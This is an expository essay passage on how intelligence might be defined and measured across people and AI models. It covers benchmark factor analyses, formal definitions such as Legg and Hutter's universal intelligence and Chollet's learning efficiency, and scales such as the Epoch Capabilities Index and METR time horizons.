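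Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks where an AI acts on its own, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, the highest share of all.

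The release dates explain part of that figure. Newer models do better than older ones on nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, with an average correlation of 0.71. By the formula above, five human tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 60%. The models are still more uniform than people, but the gap is much smaller than comparing 90% with the usual human figures would suggest.

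Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as companies' designs have diverged. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the following six months. He gives 64% on four benchmarks for models released since September 2024, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. The earlier decline is better evidence, though two groups of seven are still small samples.

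He also subtracted the first component from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he concluded that when models gain ability at one kind of task, they lose ability at another. But the subtraction alone would produce a figure close to this. His component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and if one is positive, the other four must be negative in total. Five remainders of similar size will then have an average correlation of about −1/4, even if gaining one ability doesn't reduce another.

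The positive correlations left after removing the general factor are more informative, because they suggest narrower abilities beneath it, much as psychologists find in people. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming.

Some studies find one factor and others find three. *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI, attributes the conflicting results partly to tests that don't cover enough of what intelligence involves. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough range of tests for people, and AI may need a different range.

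### Would a new kind of system fit the same scale?

The height, floor area and number of lifts of a city's office towers would correlate strongly, and we could combine them into a single score for size. A television mast would not fit that score, because it could be taller than every tower and have almost no floor area. The towers' measurements correlate because architects design the towers for the same purpose in similar ways, and height itself does not require a large floor area.

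Language models resemble the office towers. Most share a basic architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but they differ greatly in size. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on their general factor. In the three-factor study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If a company trained one design at ten sizes, and the larger versions did better on every test, the sample would show a very strong general factor. That result would show how this design's abilities change as it grows, but not that any intelligent system must have the same balance of abilities.

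A single unusual system can greatly change the correlation between two tests. Suppose five general models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a test of the board game Go, and the same numbers on a language test. The two tests correlate perfectly. If we add a specialist program that scores 10 at Go and 0 at language, the correlation drops to −0.25. A real example of such a specialist is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. Factor studies of language models leave such programs out because they can't take the tests.

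The factor score also doesn't reliably measure how far one system is above another. Krakauer rescales the scores so the weakest of the 19 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 100, and describes a model at 50 as halfway between the least and most capable. That description requires an interval scale, which percentages of correct answers don't provide. Like IQ, the score has a ceiling, since all models with perfect marks on the five benchmarks would get the same score.

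The best reply to the argument from unusual systems is that broad training makes abilities rise together, so the systems that companies build will stay close to one line. Training language models to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks at once, without a separate design for each subject, and they overtook specialised programs. The correlations also hold between different subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category. It warns that a wide spread of release dates can inflate such figures, but in Krakauer's data most of the general factor remained after he removed the trend over time.

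Abilities could also rise together because companies work on all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

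Epoch AI's analyst sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and tasks where the model acts on its own, but this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialised training material are stronger evidence, although that training might also improve other abilities.

A better test would be to measure an ability that no developer had worked on and see whether it rises with the other abilities. But outsiders don't know what material a model saw in training. Developers could also experiment in ways that psychologists can't. Gignac and Szodorai suggest varying the processing speed and efficiency of AI systems and seeing how the correlations between their abilities change. That would test Spearman's idea of a common cause directly.

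The answer affects what a threshold for superintelligence would need to include. In the deep world, a company that set out to build a superhuman programmer would probably also get a superhuman mathematician and lawyer, so a test of a few abilities could indicate the others. Such a test would not be enough in the contingent world, because a system could be far beyond people at whatever its developers had trained it to do and ordinary at everything else.

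## Formal definitions of intelligence that cover any agent

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence for one agent at a time, where an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. This differs from a general factor, which comes from comparing the members of a population and so can't give a score to a system that is unlike any other. A definition that worked for every agent would supply the single scale that the sceptic thinks is missing.

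### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to formally define intelligence for any agent. After surveying definitions by psychologists and others, they proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

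In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

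An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
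- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Complexity in this sense differs from size. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips usually have no description much shorter than the flips themselves.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, and people don't give that answer because the formula is much more complicated.

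The resulting score doesn't depend on how other agents perform, so it avoids the main problem with giving a machine an IQ. The size of a difference between scores is also meaningful, since a lead of 0.1 always means 0.1 more weighted expected reward. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation ranks higher. This program also ranks above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue can't exploit even the most obvious pattern outside chess.

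The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, characterises superintelligence using the continuum of intelligence that ends in such an agent.

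Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To find the complexity of an environment, we would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one we know. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. One option is to test an agent on a large random sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

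Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be good even if we can only approximate it. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite set of tests could rule out every pattern.

A bigger problem for a threshold above human level is that nobody knows where people are on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but wondered whether they would score much higher than some learning algorithms overall, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Doing well at any one complicated task also barely changes the score, because an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has about 10³⁰ times less weight. Two agents could therefore have almost the same universal intelligence even if one were far better at running a company.

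### Weights and the reference machine

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even with only three environments:

| | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Environment 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Neither agent has changed, but A scores higher with the first set of weights (0.525 to 0.45) and B scores higher with the second (0.6375 to 0.2625).

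Legg and Hutter's weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. The reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, determines the language. If that machine has a built-in command for chess, chess becomes a simple environment.

A program written for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so switching machines changes complexities by at most the length of the translator. But complexity appears in the exponent of the weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a change of machine could reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

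In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that without a restriction on the reference machine, its effect on an agent's score can be as large as possible. For any policy that a computer could follow, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very short program, and so a very large weight. On that machine, the chosen policy scores almost as high as any agent could, even if the policy is to do nothing. They also proved that a version of AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

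Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their proof shows that bad machines exist, but not that every reasonable machine gives a different ranking. They call their own machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. We could require that translators between the machine and some standard machine be short, but then we would have to choose the standard.

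Dominance doesn't depend on weights, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, one environment leads them to the point where they first choose different actions, then rewards the first agent forever and gives the second nothing, while another environment does the reverse. A machine could still dominate humans on a list of tasks that people care about, so anyone who defines superintelligence by dominance has to supply the list.

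### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

Suppose, for example, that a world consists of three binary digits, and we give all eight possible worlds the same weight. One forecaster predicts that the third digit will match the second, and another predicts that it will differ. Each is right in four of the eight worlds. Looking at the earlier digits doesn't help, because for every world in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks.

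Some critics have inferred from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems weight all environments equally, while their own definition does not. François Chollet adds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that our universe is a specialised environment because it has particular laws of physics, so the problems we meet are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If worlds such as 000 and 111 are more common than the rest, the first forecaster is better.

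The theorems therefore show that a ranking of agents has to assume something about which environments are likely or important, not that all agents are equally intelligent in the actual world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight those environments.

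Legg and Hutter accept that Occam's razor can fail in particular cases. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, giving the player the note for every "Yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will always answer "Yes", but the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer because it was the best choice given what the player knew. They intend their weights to reward such reasoning on average.

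### Chollet's efficiency in learning

Chollet objects that measures of performance leave out how an agent came to perform well. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes three things into account:

- priors, the knowledge an agent has before it starts learning;
- experience, the amount of practice or training data it gets;
- generalisation difficulty, which is greater the more the new situations differ from those it has practised on.

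*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a game that is new to them and to their developers. After 100 practice games, program P scores 12 points and program Q scores 70. Q stops there, while P keeps practicing and scores 95 after a million games. P is now the better player, but Q is more intelligent by Chollet's definition because it learned far more from the first 100 games.

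Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have just over three years of play, less than 1/13,000 of Five's practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

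With enough data, a developer could build a skilled program without any interesting kind of learning. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge table of situations and good responses, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game. Legg and Hutter's definition does not exclude such a program. They write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table.

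Legg and Hutter also argue against dividing by resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This counts against dividing by brain size or computing power, but less against dividing by experience. Their own measure gives slow learners lower scores because they miss rewards while they learn. Chollet's measure differs mainly in that it also adjusts for the knowledge an agent starts with.

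Whether a system passes a threshold for superintelligence could depend on which of the two definitions is used. Developers might train a system that learns slowly until it exceeds human level on almost every existing task. It would plausibly meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its effects on the world would be enormous, but by Chollet's measure it might be less intelligent than a child. If new kinds of task kept appearing, the two definitions would give more similar results over time, because a slow learner would fall behind on those tasks.

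Chollet rejects a single scale for all agents. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, and human bodies can climb Everest and swim the English Channel, but they could not survive on Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore measures intelligence over the range of tasks that people can do. A machine could exceed us by learning more efficiently within that range or by covering a wider one, and he does not claim that either is worth more.

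Chollet turned his definition into a set of abstract visual puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet doesn't claim that it is, and writes that many definitions may be valid and that he wanted a useful one.

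### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a different measure in 2008. It starts from what an agent wants and asks how small a target the agent managed to hit:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes)

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent's optimization power is 10 bits. This scale resembles the one Romero and colleagues use for the difficulty of questions, but it measures rarity among outcomes instead of people, so the size of the world's population doesn't limit it.

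But a small target can be easy to hit. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so solving it takes about 65 bits. Putting 21 books in alphabetical order also takes about 65 bits, since they have about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ possible orders, but most people would find it much easier. The number of bits also depends on how we count outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "in alphabetical order" and "not in alphabetical order", sorting the same books takes 1 bit. Choosing how to count outcomes has much the same effect as choosing weights for environments.

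To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggested dividing this quantity by the resources the agent used and looking at performance across many domains. This again requires deciding how much each domain should count.

### Proposals from 2026

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. A table of all 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits to store and scores about 0.01. A short program for multiplication can handle numbers of any length, so its score rises without limit as the numbers get longer. This is a good way to separate understanding a rule from memorising answers. But the score is relative to a domain such as arithmetic or chess, as Choi says, so we can't use it to compare a system that is good at arithmetic with one that is good at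 chess. Even within arithmetic, a short multiplication program would far outscore a person, because a human brain takes far more bits to describe.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This explains why a perfect forecaster who never acts on a forecast seems less than fully intelligent. The weak point is the word "benefit", because ranking a person against an AI system requires a common standard for what benefits each of them. It also requires a way to compare an excellent forecaster with a mediocre one who makes better use of what it knows.

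*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's fraction to living things. It divides the gain in competence by the total data, energy, development and time used, then multiplies the result by a factor for how well the system keeps itself going. Adding these quantities requires an exchange rate between, say, a kilowatt-hour and an hour of practice. A slow learner that uses little energy ranks above a fast one that uses a lot only if the rate gives energy enough weight relative to time.

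### Realists and pluralists

Some researchers think these difficulties are technical and that a better definition will overcome them, while others think there is no single thing to define. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two camps realists and pluralists. Realists hold that one universal process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Many researchers are somewhere in between. For example, Oldenburg and colleagues cite Chollet's test as realist, though Chollet rejects an absolute scale.

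Their example for the pluralists is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where there are obstacles to get around and landmarks to steer by. The ant's method and steering by landmarks are each best in their own setting, so pluralists see no universally best method for either to approximate.

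Realists can reply that ants and people are solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "planning a route" on the ant. Realists also point to physics, where universal laws govern phenomena as different as weather and magnets. Pluralists respond that this comparison assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which is the claim in dispute.

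Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If we can judge each creature only in its own setting, every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The dispute also affects what people fear from AI. Realists tend to see superintelligence as the main danger, while pluralists expect various dangers in different fields.

The realists' first and third claims don't depend on each other. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks agents by results alone, so it would work the same way if every agent used a different process. Even if all intelligent systems shared one process, we would still need weights to rank a system that was better at proofs against one better at errands.

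The ant raises the same problem as agents A and B. Its method scores well in deserts and badly in forests, so its rank depends on how much each terrain counts. Pluralists are right that we can't get those weights from the animals themselves. But a traveller who knows how much of a route is desert and how much is forest can weight the terrains accordingly and get a definite ranking. For an AI system, the weights come from deciding which tasks to include and how much each one matters. People can disagree about those choices and still agree on what intelligence is.

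## Scales that place people and AI models together

Without an agreed definition of intelligence, people measure AI models by choosing tasks, seeing which systems succeed, and putting the results on a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates task difficulty from AI models' results alone. METR's time horizons, and a newer set of scales that rate tasks by the abilities they demand, use human performance as the reference. All three rely on a curve from the item response models that psychologists use for exams.

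### Ability, difficulty and perfect scores

An item response model gives the chance that a test-taker with ability C succeeds at a question of difficulty D:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

If ability, C, equals difficulty, D, the chance is 50%. The slope, a, determines how fast the chance changes as ability and difficulty move apart. With C = 2, D = 1 and a = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With a = 2, it is about 88%. The Rasch model is the special case in which every question has the same slope.

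We can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so statisticians estimate them by finding the values that would make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. This works well for a test-taker who gets some questions right and others wrong, but it fails for one who gets every question right.

Suppose a system answers ten questions of difficulty 1, all with a slope of 1, and gets every one right. The chance of ten correct answers would be 4% if its ability were 2, 62% if it were 4, 94% if it were 6, and 99.9% if it were 10. A higher ability always fits the answers better, so there is no finite best estimate. The perfect score shows that the system's ability is well above the difficulty of these questions, but not how far above. Similarly, no finite difficulty fits best for a question that every test-taker fails.

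A statistician can force a finite score by adding an assumption, such as a penalty for extreme values, but the score then depends on how heavy the penalty is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Early language models score near zero on the hardest ones, and recent models score near 100% on the easiest, so two models released years apart may have no informative test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

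In this invented example, the old and new models have never taken the same test:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 73% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A score of 73% then means a model is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is 1 unit below. The middle model is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 2 units apart and the new model is 4 units above the old one. The predicted scores for the missing results are about 5% for the old model on the hard benchmark and about 95% for the new model on the easy one.

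Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single question and a model's percentage score as its chance of success. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect one test with another.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions would be the same if we added 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense language questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Gaps between capabilities can be compared if the curve fits, in the same limited sense as gaps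 between Elo ratings.

Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. One of their suggestions is to use a familiar gap as a unit. On their scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05, and OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that gap above GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with updated data and a different numerical scale. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126 points and GPT-5 150, and in September 2026 it gave OpenAI's Astra 167. The gap between GPT-5 and Astra is about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

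Their other suggestion is to translate capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. They fitted a formula to some of the models that have both measures and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the horizon grows exponentially when capability grows steadily. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

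Some claims about AI progress depend on the gaps being right. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

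A single score hides differences such as the Claude models' relative weakness in vision. Google's Gemini models did better than their scores predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. The score also depends on arbitrary choices about which benchmarks to include. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions would count about twice as much.

People could take the benchmarks too, but Ho and colleagues' data include only AI models. A few human results exist for individual benchmarks. Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while leading models scored 85 to 88% in the results they cite. That would place the specialists below those models in this kind of science. But a chemist who does well on chemistry questions may not know how to start a number theory problem or fix a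 bug in a large program, so her overall score would depend heavily on how many of the 38 benchmarks involved chemistry.

The index doesn't use people to set difficulties, so it can extend past human level as long as the questions are hard enough. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, such as the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, were well beyond the best models. They suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty, because almost no model had scored well enough to show how hard the tests were. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on that tier, so a test that is too hard to measure the best models can become too easy in about a year.

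### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time people took when checking the task.

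METR then has an AI model attempt each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits the item response curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. It does not measure how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

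A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than have an even chance at each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at how the model did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

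The horizon also depends greatly on how reliable the system must be. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours, so the ratio between the two is approximate.

In the February figures, going from 50% to 80% reliability divides the horizon by about 14. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so if the same curve held up to 99%, going from 50% to 99% would divide the horizon by about 6,000, leaving about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend over time, but at a very different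 level. A capability threshold based on a time horizon would have to specify the reliability as well as the number of hours.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, for much the same reason as with the system with ten correct answers. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model to complete. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a set of tasks that can measure horizons of one working day would need to measure horizons of two working weeks a year later.

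The people whose times METR uses have little background knowledge of each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows a company's software might do the same work much faster. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

In principle the scale can go far beyond 16 hours, since some projects take a person years. But METR would need several skilled people to spend years on the same project, and many of them might fail. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, which suggests counting person-years instead. Person-years treat a thousand people working for a year as equal to one person working for a thousand years, but few projects would go equally well both ways. METR also excludes work that a team could easily divide up,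 so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The scale doesn't cover tasks that no person can complete. A chess program may find a move that no grandmaster would find, however long she thought about it, so we can't measure that move in hours of human work.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales to show why a system fails, which a single time horizon can't do. Eleven scales are for broad abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would expect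 the system to fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

Each scale has a written description of levels 0 to 5, with examples. The researchers had GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the researchers rated 900 cases and discussed the ones they disagreed on. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

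Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time. They estimated it using only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 got 62% of such questions right for knowledge of natural science, and its estimated ability was 4.3.

This number is more stable than the percentage. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of its hardest questions, Llama's percentage would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would remain 4.3. Adding new AI models to the study wouldn't change the estimate either. On the Epoch index, by contrast, new models can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, and therefore the scores of older models.

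The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The figures in the 2025 paper instead measure how often the method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 88% for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of question. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, it scored 84% on familiar kinds, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks.

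Roughly one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the researchers had in mind elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. These levels are based on how few people can answer a question, whereas METR's measure is based on how long a task takes people. Copying out a long document by hand might take ten hours, though almost anyone could do it. METR's measure would rate that as harder than a ten-minute puzzle that only one person in 10,000 could solve, but these levels would rate it as easier.

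The curve that Zhou and colleagues fit supports comparisons between differences in level, but not the claim that one level is twice another. They say that level 6 demands twice as much as level 3, in the sense that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But with a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 8 would have log odds of 5 at level 3 and 2 at level 6, which is less than half. A model with an ability of 12 would go from 9 to 6, which is more than half.

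The scale is also weak at the top, because level 5 includes all questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models still got many of them right. To keep their estimates finite, the researchers added an artificial data point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight in fitting the curve. As a result, some models received abilities above 5. Those numbers partly reflect the assumption about level 20, and more questions at levels 6 and 7 would be a better basis for them.

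### Levels for the world population

"One person in 10,000" was only a rule of thumb in that work, and test takers are rarely typical of humanity. Romero and colleagues tried to find out how many people worldwide could answer each test question. They collected text-only questions with human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public ICAR reasoning tests, and the health study UK Biobank.

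Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how such a sample would score. They gave a model the question, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate. The model then estimated the rate for the target population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for what people forget after leaving school.

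They tested the approach on cases where they knew the right answer. They gave the models results for one group, such as younger people, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

The results for TIMSS were much worse, with average errors of 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted rates, so by that measure the language models made the estimates worse. TIMSS covers many countries and more varied material, which makes it more like the problem the researchers want to solve. Even this test was easier than estimating the success rate of the whole world, because each group was part of the population whose results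 the model had to estimate.

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated success rates with the levels in the original scales. If the rule of thumb were right, each step up a scale would make success ten times rarer. They found very different figures:

| Scale | How much rarer success becomes with each level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | About 32 times |
| Attention | About 17 times |
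| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | About 6.7 times |
| Knowledge | About 5.1 times |
| Comprehension and expression | Hardly at all |

Going from level 2 to level 4 makes success about 1,000 times rarer on the volume scale, 26 times rarer on the knowledge scale, and almost no rarer on the comprehension scale. A system with an ability of 4 on all three scales would therefore rank very differently against people on each one. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels appeared easier rather than harder, probably because it had too few questions at levels 3 and 4. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that current AI models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

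A more basic objection is that what is difficult for people may differ from what is difficult for machines. If so, the number of people who fail a question is a poor guide to how capable a machine must be to answer it. Romero and colleagues reply that people and AI models tend to make errors in the same places when researchers find a good measure of difficulty. In earlier work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, both made more errors on harder versions. METR similarly found that models fail more often at tasks that take people longer.

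This reply justifies using the scales for prediction, but it doesn't show that a level means the same thing for a person and a machine. A correlation across a wide range of tasks can coexist with large disagreements at any one level, as with GPT-5 and the tasks that take people about two hours. These disagreements matter most when someone uses the scale to decide whether a system has passed a particular threshold.

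### Calibration above the human range

Scales based on rarity or human time end where no person succeeds. Beyond that point, we need another way to tell which of two systems has done better.

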